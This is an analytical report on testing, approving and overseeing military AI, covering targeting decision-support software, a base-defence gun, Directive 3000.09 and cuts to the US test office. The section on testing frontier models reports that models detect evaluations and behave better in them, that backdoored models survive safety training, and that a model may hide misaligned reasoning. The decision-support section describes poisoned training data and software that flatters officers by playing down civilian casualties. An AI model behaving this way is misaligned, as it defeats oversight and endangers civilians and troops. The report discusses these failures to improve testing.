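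Many laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias because their participants had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Officers who choose targets may therefore be less prone to it, but someone approving the 300th target of a shift may pay little more attention than an online worker.

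### When software shapes the choice

A reviewer can reject a bad recommendation but cannot choose an option that the software never showed. This is the central concern of *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

In their example, an analyst asks for targets and receives a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of harm to civilians. The analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already nearby, and the software suggests a bomb with a larger blast radius. The analyst makes the choice at every stage, but only from the options the software presents. If the software ranks 200 sites and displays ten, an underestimate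 of civilian harm could push a site beside a school into the top ten, and the analyst would never see the safer site it displaced.

The memo divides such systems' failures into technical and institutional ones. On the technical side, an enemy may corrupt the training data, feed the system false inputs or plant behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A misaligned system may prefer targets that are easy to confirm, apply familiar doctrine to an enemy it does not fit, recommend escalation, or tell officers what they want to hear, for instance by playing down civilian casualties.

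The institutional failures can occur even when the software works well. Besides automation bias, they include *confirmation bias*, in which people accept whatever fits their expectations, and a habit of leaving the reasoning to the software. Over time, operators may lose the skill to assess a target without the machine.

Researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments with frontier models, but the memo gives no confirmed case from military operations. Its claim about shaping choices needs less evidence, because any ranked list makes some options easier to choose than others. Human staff officers also narrow a commander's options, but a commander can ask them what they left out, and they don't produce thousands of recommendations a day.

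Rosen and Anderson-Samways make four recommendations:

- Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. For each engagement, a named person would be accountable, operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the system would keep readable records of its reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a means of warfare.
- Fund research on testing these systems, protecting them from manipulation and detecting misalignment, including trials in realistic simulated combat.
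- Set purchasing standards for reliability and for how easily people can monitor a system.
- Train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise the failures.

The first recommendation addresses a real gap, but it would need numerical standards to work. If targeting has four stages and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 340 targets a day at every stage takes 227 hours, compared with 57 for one review per target. Without more reviewers, each check would become shorter. Naming an accountable person does not give that person more time. Records of the software's reasoning would help investigators, but more text could make a hurried officer trust the software more. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no minimum time or catch rate, so extending it to decision-support software would still allow approvals that are only a formality.

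### AI as a second check

People make errors too, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did, so removing the AI would not eliminate errors. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even an imperfect AI can make people safer if it makes different mistakes from theirs. Suppose a person notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI notices 70 percent. If their errors are independent, together they would miss 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3). A tired person who misses half of the hazards alone would miss 15 percent with the AI.

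Some evidence comes from medicine, where Radpour cites research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent, and other research that found 37 percent fewer misdiagnoses in emergency medicine.

The 6 percent depends on the person staying as alert as before. Suppose the person always accepts the AI's warnings but relaxes when it gives none, and so notices only 40 percent of the hazards the AI misses. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent, only slightly better than the 20 percent the person would miss alone. If the person notices fewer than a third of the hazards the AI misses, adding the AI increases the number missed overall.

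Radpour's argument concerns laboratory safety, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes. A false report of an enemy headquarters may lead to a strike that kills the people inside the building. The argument therefore best supports AI that looks for reasons not to strike, such as a playground in a recent image or a friendly drone's tag. A mistaken warning from such a system delays an attack, which can do harm, but usually less than a mistaken strike.

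AI can also protect a military's own people by warning them of danger. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time for threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is an official's account, and it doesn't measure whether losses fell. But such a warning could save a crew, and a false one might only mean a detour.

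### Designing the review

To keep their errors separate from the software's, reviewers could look at the original picture and reports and record an answer before seeing the software's label and score. Maven draws a yellow box around each possible target, which is useful when analysts have too many images to search, but at the review stage the box suggests the answer. If judging first adds five minutes per target, reviewing 340 targets a day would take about 28 more hours of work.

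Every participant in the West Point test answered before seeing the advice, which may be one reason so few followed it when it was wrong. The experiment cannot show how much this order helped, because it had no comparison group that saw the advice first. A military could find out cheaply by running an exercise in which half its reviewers answer before seeing the advice and half answer after.

Reviewers also need training on the specific tool they use. An earlier study of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. A short general course on AI could therefore make officers overconfident. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, want the specialists who fit AI into command structures to teach users how to interpret its output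 and to keep other sources of intelligence in use. They describe how the Japanese navy trusted its codes so much in 1943 that it transmitted Admiral Yamamoto's entire flight plan, which the Americans decrypted before shooting down his aircraft. Regular exercises without the AI would also help officers keep the skills they need to question it.

A unit can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors among the real recommendations. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70 percent, but with so few planted errors the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. If they catch 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 64 to 76 percent. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they know some recommendations are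 wrong.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes the software has made, since obvious ones would make reviewers look better than they are. Planting errors is also hazardous, as NORAD found in 1979 when test data reached its live warning screens. A planted target must never reach an aircraft, even if someone approves it, so separate code should remove it before any order leaves the review office. Units should start with fixed targets that nobody plans to strike for days. With the gun, they should plant errors only in drills.

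These safeguards don't work if recommendations arrive faster than people can check them. If each check takes ten minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 120 recommendations an hour, so the software should release no more than that. It should hold the rest or let them expire, and never approve them without a check. A commander may need to shorten the check for a missile launcher that is about to fire, but the system should record each exception so that shortened checks don't become routine.

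If 12 drones arrive in a minute, the gun's operator has five seconds for each, and neither the gun nor a better screen can add time. People can exercise more judgement before the raid, when the commander chooses a tested setting and staff confirm which friendly drones are in the air. During the raid, the operator should watch for signs that the gun as a whole is malfunctioning, such as several drones tagged as friendly appearing on its target list, and have a switch that stops it completely.

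## Testing and how much evidence is enough

The fault tree for the base-defence gun put the chance of shooting at a friendly drone at five in a million flights, by multiplying guessed error rates for the classifier (1 in 1,000), the tag receiver (1 in 100) and the operator (1 in 2). Before the gun enters service, testers have to check whether these numbers are right and decide how many trials they need before relying on the numbers.

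### From stored pictures to a working base

The easiest tests use *held-out data*, labelled pictures that engineers set aside before training. A good score shows that the network has done more than memorize the training pictures, and a computer can repeat the test on 10,000 pictures in minutes. But the score will be misleadingly high if the held-out pictures are near-copies of the training ones. One flight's video contains hundreds of almost identical frames, so engineers should hold out whole flights rather than random frames.

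Reusing test pictures also inflates the score. Suppose engineers train 50 versions of the classifier, each with a true error rate of 1 percent, and test them all on the same 1,000 pictures. Each version should make about ten errors, but if their errors are unrelated, the luckiest will typically make about four. The engineers would choose that version and report an error rate of 0.4 percent. They can avoid this by setting aside a second set of pictures and using it only to test the version they chose.

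In a *simulation*, the gun's real software runs on invented sensor data. Engineers can stage a thousand raids overnight, including ones too dangerous to try, such as one in which a friendly drone flies low over the village. Because the parts run together, a simulation can reveal faults like the stop that lapses while a friendly drone is still in range. It cannot reveal faults caused by anything its programmers left out, such as dirt on the camera lens.

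Hardware trials at a firing range add heat, vibration and worn motors. On the Guardrails flights, for example, the F-16's real controls proved less precise than those in the model. But each trial takes a crew, a drone and a cleared range, so a project may manage only a few hundred. The results overstate performance if every drone arrives alone and from a known direction.

In an *operational test*, ordinary soldiers use the gun in conditions close to combat, against an opposing team that may change its tactics. On the first day the gun might stop 18 of 20 drones. By the third day the team has learned to attack in fog and to fly close behind friendly drones, and the gun stops only 11 of 20. An average over the three days would be too optimistic, because a real enemy would keep using what worked. With only 20 drones in the third day's sample, the true rate for that day could be anywhere from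 about 32 to 77 percent. The soldiers also know they are in a test, so they may be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

Limited fielding puts the gun at a few real bases with restrictions. For example, it might record what it would have done while its firing circuit stays disconnected. The drones, weather and operators are real, but the bases may not be raided during the trial. If operators approve each shot, testers have to count the software's wrong recommendations as well as accidents, because an absence of accidents may only mean that the operators caught every mistake.

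### The rule of three

Suppose the gun wrongly fires with probability p in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a wrongful firing is (1 − p)^n. To find the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time, testers can solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

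If n trials produce no failures, the *rule of three* puts the failure rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

To show that a gun fires wrongly in fewer than one in 10,000 engagements, testers need about 30,000 trials with no wrongful firings. If each friendly drone that flies past the gun counts as an engagement, a base with 20 flights a day would take 1,500 days, or about four years. Twenty such bases, recording their guns' decisions with the firing circuits disconnected, would take 75 days.

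A single failure makes the task longer:

| Wrongful firings seen in n trials | Highest rate still plausible | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

If engineers change the software to correct the failure, they have a new version and, strictly speaking, must restart the count of trials. A gun that meets the requirement can also fail the test by chance. If its true rate of wrongful firing is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a wrongful firing. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74 percent.

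The calculation also assumes that the trials represent real use. Suppose snow falls during one flight in 50, but all 30,000 trials took place in summer. The gun could shoot at every friendly drone it meets in snow, and more summer trials would not reveal this. Its real rate would then be one in 50, or 200 times the limit.

Testing the classifier and the receiver separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole system. Showing directly that the gun shoots at fewer than five friendly drones per million would take 600,000 trials without a failure. But 3,000 such trials can show that the classifier mislabels fewer than one drone in 1,000, and 300 can show that the receiver misses fewer than one tag in 100. Multiplying these rates ignores causes that make both parts fail at once, so testers also have to try the parts together, for example on drones with sensor pods.

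### Why simulation is needed and how to check it

Routine flights provide plenty of friendly drones, but testers have to stage the raids. Assuming each raid costs $10,000, staging 30,000 would cost $300 million. A simulator could run that many in a few weeks.

To check the simulator's realism, testers can stage perhaps 200 live raids, use the simulator to predict each result beforehand, and compare the predictions with what happens. They should compare the intermediate measurements as well as whether the gun fired correctly. Suppose the simulator predicts that labels arrive when a drone is 750 metres away, but in the live raids they arrive at 690. The gun still opens fire at 600, so a drone flying at 30 metres a second leaves the operator three seconds to react instead of five. The gun might make no mistakes in either setting, so comparing only the final results would miss this difference.

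The simulator should also reproduce the failures that occur in live trials. If the gun fails three times at the range but never in simulations of the same conditions, a clean simulated record is weak evidence that the gun is safe.

Even if a simulator matches reality in all 200 raids used to check it, by the rule of three this shows only that it misses a real failure in fewer than 1.5 percent of raids. A million simulated raids without a failure would not lower that limit, because they add no information about how the simulator differs from reality. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures and choosing which live trials to run than for proving that a failure rate is very low. It can support stronger claims about well-understood physics, such as how far a barrel turns before it stops, because engineers can check the formulas separately.

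### What to retest after a change

A test result applies to one version of a system in one kind of place. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious case, in which engineers train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in Europe. Each adjustment suits the model better to Europe and may make it worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them. This argument rests on how such models generally behave, without measurements from a weapon, but it is a good reason to test a system in every region where it will be used.

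Repeating every test after every change is rarely practical. If the contractor retrains the classifier each month, one base records only 600 friendly flights before the next version arrives, enough to support an error rate below one in 200. Even 20 bases together record only 12,000, enough to support a rate below one in 4,000. A military that wants both monthly updates and a limit of one in 10,000 has to reuse some earlier results and work out which ones still apply.

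| Change | What to retest | What probably still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Labels, firing threshold, detector for unfamiliar objects, how well operators catch errors | Forbidden arc, ammunition lock, tag receiver |
| New camera | The same, plus how far away labels arrive | Forbidden arc, ammunition lock, tag receiver |
| Move from a forest to a desert | Labels, motors in the heat, the forbidden arc around new villages | Timers and the ammunition lock, if they tolerate heat and dust |
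| New enemy drone | How many hostile drones the gun catches | Most results for friendly drones |

The simple interlocks appear mostly in the last column because, like a runtime monitor, they do not depend on the network's weights.

Engineers should run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same pictures and look at where they disagree. Suppose each makes 20 errors on 10,000 pictures, but the new version corrects 15 of the old errors and makes 15 new ones. The error rate has not changed, but if all 15 new errors involve one type of friendly drone, the base may start losing drones of that type. Engineers should also keep every picture that has caused a failure and test each new version on it, which is called *regression testing*. Directive 3000.09 requires such tests when a weapon's software changes after its operational test, to check that the change has not weakened critical safety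 features.

### Assurance cases

Someone has to judge from all these results whether the gun is safe enough. An *assurance case* is a structured argument from evidence to a safety claim. For the gun, the main claim might be that it shoots at fewer than one friendly drone in 10,000 within its operating envelope. The table shows part of the argument.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
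| The gun receives nearly every friendly drone's tag | Flights past the receiver | Nothing blocks the antenna |
| The classifier rarely labels a friendly drone hostile | Held-out pictures and range trials | Drones look as they did in the trials |
| Operators catch some of the remaining errors | Drills with wrong labels | Operators are as alert in service as in drills |
| Tag and classifier errors rarely coincide | Trials with pods and other added equipment | Testers thought of all the equipment that matters |

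Writing down the assumptions makes it easier to see which claims to recheck after a change. When a new pod arrives, the table immediately shows that three of the four need rechecking.

The main weakness of assurance cases is that people usually write them to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that supports that claim. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. An independent reviewer whose job is to refute the argument can reduce this bias.

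A long argument can look stronger than it is. If the main claim depends on ten independent supporting claims and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent.

### Why frontier models are harder to test

The gun does one task, so testers can describe the objects it will encounter and test it on a sample of them. Officers can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, and they find new uses for it after testing ends. Testers cannot representatively sample questions that nobody has thought of yet, so the rule of three cannot give a failure rate for the model as a whole.

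Testers can still measure a model's reliability in one narrow use. To find out whether it drops words like "possibly" when it summarises informants' reports, they could run it on 3,000 past reports. If it never drops such a word, they can conclude that it does so in fewer than one in 1,000 reports of the same kind. The result would not apply to strike plans or to reports in another language.

Scoring is also harder, because someone has to judge whether a summary is faithful, whereas it is obvious whether a gun fired. If the judge notices only 70 percent of errors, 3,000 apparently clean summaries provide as much evidence as about 2,100 perfectly checked ones, and the upper limit they support for the error rate rises to one in 700. Answers can also change between runs, as they did in the nuclear scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, so a single good answer to each question is weak evidence.

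A model may also behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. In some evaluations for misalignment, according to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. Both models date from 2025, so a military buying a newer one should ask for that model's own figures. CNAS expects the problem to grow because more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, appears to make models much more aware of tests.

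Suppose a model detects 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 600 of them provide evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The results therefore support a limit of one failure in 200 cases, not the one in 1,000 that a tester would infer from all 3,000. If the model detected every test, no number of clean results would provide evidence of its ordinary behaviour.

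Testers can make a model less likely to notice that it is being tested by building tests from records of real work. They can also repeat Anthropic's experiment, though it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a buyer may not have. Reading a model's written reasoning can also help, because some models reveal an intention to deceive there. But CNAS warns against rejecting every model whose reasoning contains signs of misalignment, because developers might then train their models to leave out those signs without changing the behaviour.

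Hidden behaviour can survive testing even when a model does not detect that it is being tested. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In other work, after safety training, models appeared aligned on questions similar to those used in the training but remained misaligned on other tasks. CNAS concludes that anyone making a high-stakes decision about using a model should also consider how its developer trained it.

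### What is left of the US test office

In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the most realistic tests. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including one over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in the Vietnam War. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, so the military services that want a weapon cannot overrule the office's findings.

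In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts (106 of them filled) to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes him as saying the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the number of posts had risen to 45 by September 2025.

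The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not account for the whole fall. The office had about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts and almost four afterwards, not counting military staff. The order also eliminated the office's unit for emerging technologies.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Staff lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and deception that can make AI fail, and lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. The auditors identified a risk but reported no case of a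 weapon reaching troops with a fault the office would otherwise have found.

Congress objected but has not reversed the cuts. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Lawmakers also directed the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation, but the office missed the deadline and had still not reported by May 2026, according to Military Times. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

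By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), they asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December and not yet law, has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

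The existing rules on testing autonomous weapons are demanding. Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would write a similar requirement into law and make the test office responsible for checking that the weapons work in such conditions. The office has fewer than half its former posts, so it could probably do this properly for only a few systems.

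### The case for testing less, and faster routes

Hegseth argues that slow testing also endangers soldiers. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. The number of trials required partly supports him. The gun needs 300 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 percent, 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1 percent and 30,000 to show a rate below 0.01 percent. As with the radio tags, the delay from testing can cause more deaths than it prevents.

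After a few hundred trials, the base could start using the gun with the operator approving each shot, while the software records what it would have done alone. The base would then have some protection during the remaining trials, most of which would come from routine flights. Approval takes time, so more hostile drones would get through than with an automatic gun.

Earlier and more frequent tests can also save time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short rounds, gathering users' opinions throughout and using *digital twins*, simulations kept up to date with data from the real system. The Department of Defense fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter to Hegseth, the department had acted on none of them by August 2026.

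The Department's streamlined route for buying weapons, the middle tier of acquisition, already skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on this route, and its staff feared that the services could use it to avoid operational tests. Faster purchases don't require fewer tests, but with so little oversight, outsiders have trouble telling whether a project was tested quickly or barely tested.

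The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May 2026, proposes several ways to speed up testing and deployment. One provision would set up regional test centres in places suited to simulating realistic threats, which could shorten the wait for a test range. Another aims to put new AI models on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The tests listed in that provision concern security, apart from unspecified "technical assessments", but the models would still have to meet existing testing requirements.

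Thirty days is enough to test a model for one narrow use. A team that checks 100 summaries a day would check 3,000 in that time. But 30 days is too short to test everything staff might do on a shared platform. The Department could therefore release a model for office work after 30 days and prohibit its use for target nominations until someone has tested that use.

The draft would also require procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after major changes to software, models, data or the setting in which people use them. The committee's summary calls this "rapid revalidation", but fielding a changed system quickly is not the same as retesting it quickly. Another clause requires testing in proportion to the risk but doesn't specify how much must happen before the changed system goes back into use. If every base gets the gun's new classifier on the first day and the tests follow a month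 later, each base will by then have flown about 600 friendly drones past a gun whose error rate nobody has measured.

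## Approving a system and watching it in use

Even a gun that has passed every test may shoot at a friendly drone. The danger that remains after all the safeguards is called the *residual risk*, and in the United States a named official has to accept it before soldiers use the gun.

The rank of the official who must accept a risk depends on its level in the matrix of severity and probability. Under the Department of Defense's buying rules, a project's own manager can accept a low or medium risk. A programme executive officer, who runs a group of related projects, must sign for a serious risk, and the service's most senior buying official must sign for a high one. The radio tags reduce the risk of a falling wreck killing someone from high to serious, so a lower-ranking official can accept it. A high or serious risk also needs the agreement of a representative of the troops who will use the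 gun, but not of anyone representing the villagers beyond the fence.

Accepting hazards one at a time can hide the total risk. Suppose a gun has 20 independent hazards, each with a 2 percent chance of killing someone during the gun's years of service. Each may look tolerable, but the chance that at least one kills somebody is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. An official who is asked to accept one of these hazards therefore needs to see the other 19 as well.

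### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Weapons with autonomous functions must also meet Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. That deadline has passed, apparently without a new public text. The rules described here date from January 2023, and an unpublished update may already have replaced them.

The first version dates from November 2012. FAS, a research group founded by atomic scientists, reported at the time that the policy was meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the 2023 version keeps that aim. According to Breaking Defense, the revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 by adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise on reviews, but it placed no major new limits on the weapons.

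The 2023 text of the directive requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For the gun, that judgement might consist of choosing a setting at the start of the shift. Many people, including some in the military, wrongly believe that the directive forbids weapons to fire without a human decision. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who made this mistake in 2021. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Department official who made a similar claim, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

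The Department of Defense's design rules match several of the safeguards described earlier. A weapon must complete its attack within limits of time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. Its screens must show its status and distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's. Staff must be able to audit its data sources. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. These rules apply however the Department buys the weapon.

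None of these requirements contains a number. Tests have to give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, and failures have to fall to "acceptable levels", so a gun could pass after 300 trials without a failure or after 30,000. The directive makes one under secretary responsible for setting research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A single figure would not suit every weapon, but each project team could state its own before testing starts, so that nobody can choose it afterwards to fit the results.

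### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three of the Department's most senior officials, once before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The table shows the main points they have to check.

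| Subject | Before formal development | Before entry into service |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations with the real screens and training have shown it |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can correct unexpected behaviour quickly |
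| Law | Lawyers have made a preliminary review | Lawyers have reviewed the weapon |

The first review may come late. For most projects, formal development begins after the preliminary design review, when engineers have already chosen the main parts and how they connect. If the officials want the gun to have a receiver for radio tags, they may be asking engineers to change an existing design.

The base-defence gun probably needs neither review. The directive exempts weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment rather than people and an operator supervises them. It also exempts similar weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, weapons whose targets an operator always selects, and some non-lethal weapons. An exempt gun still has to meet the rules on design, testing and legal review, and officials have to document why it qualifies.

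There is a reasonable case for exempting the gun, because its task is narrow, it stays in one place, and a drone attack leaves no time to consult anyone. But the exemption depends on the operator being able to stop the gun. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets people stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. The gun's operator has five seconds for a slow drone and 2.5 for a fast one. If trials show that operators almost never stop the gun in time, it arguably does not meet the definition, and the three officials should review it. Whoever documents the exemption should have to attach the trial results.

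The exemption also covers only a particular use of a weapon. If a commander moves the gun to a roadside and sets it to fire at vehicles, it needs senior approval even though its software has not changed. A weapon with both manual and automatic modes counts as autonomous too, so a contractor cannot avoid the review by adding a manual setting.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Moving from forest to desert could require one. Monthly retraining is harder to classify because each version may differ only slightly from the last, while the twelfth differs greatly from the approved one. Reviewing every version would mean 12 reviews a year for one weapon. It would be better to compare each new version with the approved one and require a review once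 the two label more than a set share of test pictures differently.

In an urgent case, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials involved. The waiver sensibly does not cover the rules on design and testing. But the directive sets no expiry date for the waiver, so a weapon that skipped the review because of a war could stay in service long after the war ended.

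Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have been through one, seven years after the first version of the policy. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that after the revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Some secrecy is justified, since a list of approved weapons would help an enemy prepare, but a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less and still show whether officials ever turn a weapon down.

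### Software that only recommends

The directive covers only weapons, so a decision-support system that recommends 5,000 targets a day needs none of the three signatures, although a small armed drone may need all of them. The decision-support system falls under the Department's general AI policy, Responsible AI, which a central office promotes and the services carry out.

That office is small. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. The Department counted 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The services are supposed to do most of the oversight themselves, but the council where they and the central office discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the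 64 tasks in the Department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete.

Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds that officials acknowledge AI projects, including weapons, do not always follow the Department's guidelines closely. Missing a guideline does not necessarily make a system dangerous, and an unfinished task may be only a training course. But people outside the services have little capacity to find out which gaps matter. GAO recommends fixing the staff shortage and giving the council defined duties and a meeting schedule.

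The Department's January 2026 strategy also changed what Responsible AI means. GAO notes that it now includes using models without a supplier's limits on lawful military uses. According to the Arms Control Association, a dispute followed with Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The Department responded with what the Association calls unprecedented coercive actions.

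A supplier may object to a military use of its model because it knows the model is unreliable at that task, in which case the objection is evidence about safety. There is a good argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its armed forces fight, and a supplier could also change its terms in the middle of a war. But an official who overrules the supplier should have test results for that task, produced by someone outside the office that wants to use the model.

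### What the June memorandum adds

Besides ordering the update, the White House requires a review of the directive every year. This is a large change, since the 2012 version went more than ten years without revision. The White House also asked for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days, a period that ended on 3 October. All AI in national security has to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied conditions, including some the system was not designed for. That is a reason to test the gun in fog, even if its operating envelope excludes it.

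Responsibility stays with commanders and agency heads. In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz observe that this places accountability inside the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. A commander can act at once when a weapon goes wrong, whereas an outside regulator would need time and access. The weakness is that the same chain of command chose the weapon and wants it to succeed.

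The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from malfunctions as well as attacks. Its public sections never use the term again. A classified annex may use it, but the published text does not require anyone to report an accident.

An updated directive would have to account for changes in the Pentagon's organisation. The 2023 text makes the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing weapons, testing them and submitting them for review. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a new manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems in mid-2026. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with powers like those of a service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports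 that the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The deadlines in that article concern careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, and none concerns safety approval. The duties that the 2023 text gives such commands are mainly about using weapons. If the new command starts buying weapons, the directive needs to make it responsible for their safety too.

Hegseth is also trying to speed up the purchase of weapons like the base-defence gun. An October order was meant to hasten counter-drone work, and *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson promising not to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later memo meant to reform the long approval processes for buying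 and fielding such weapons. Some of the delay is probably paperwork that prevents no accidents. But guns that defend bases already skip the senior review, so the ordinary approvals are the only ones they still go through.

### Proposals in Congress

The Department can rewrite or waive its own directive but cannot change a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. The rules would write the existing review process into law and add detail to the phrase about human judgement. The Arms Control Association reports that they largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

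| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of judgement | The same, plus supervision and a means to intervene or stop |
| Failure | End the attack or ask the operator if it cannot stay within its limits | Fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control |
| Records | Data sources that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind each choice of target |
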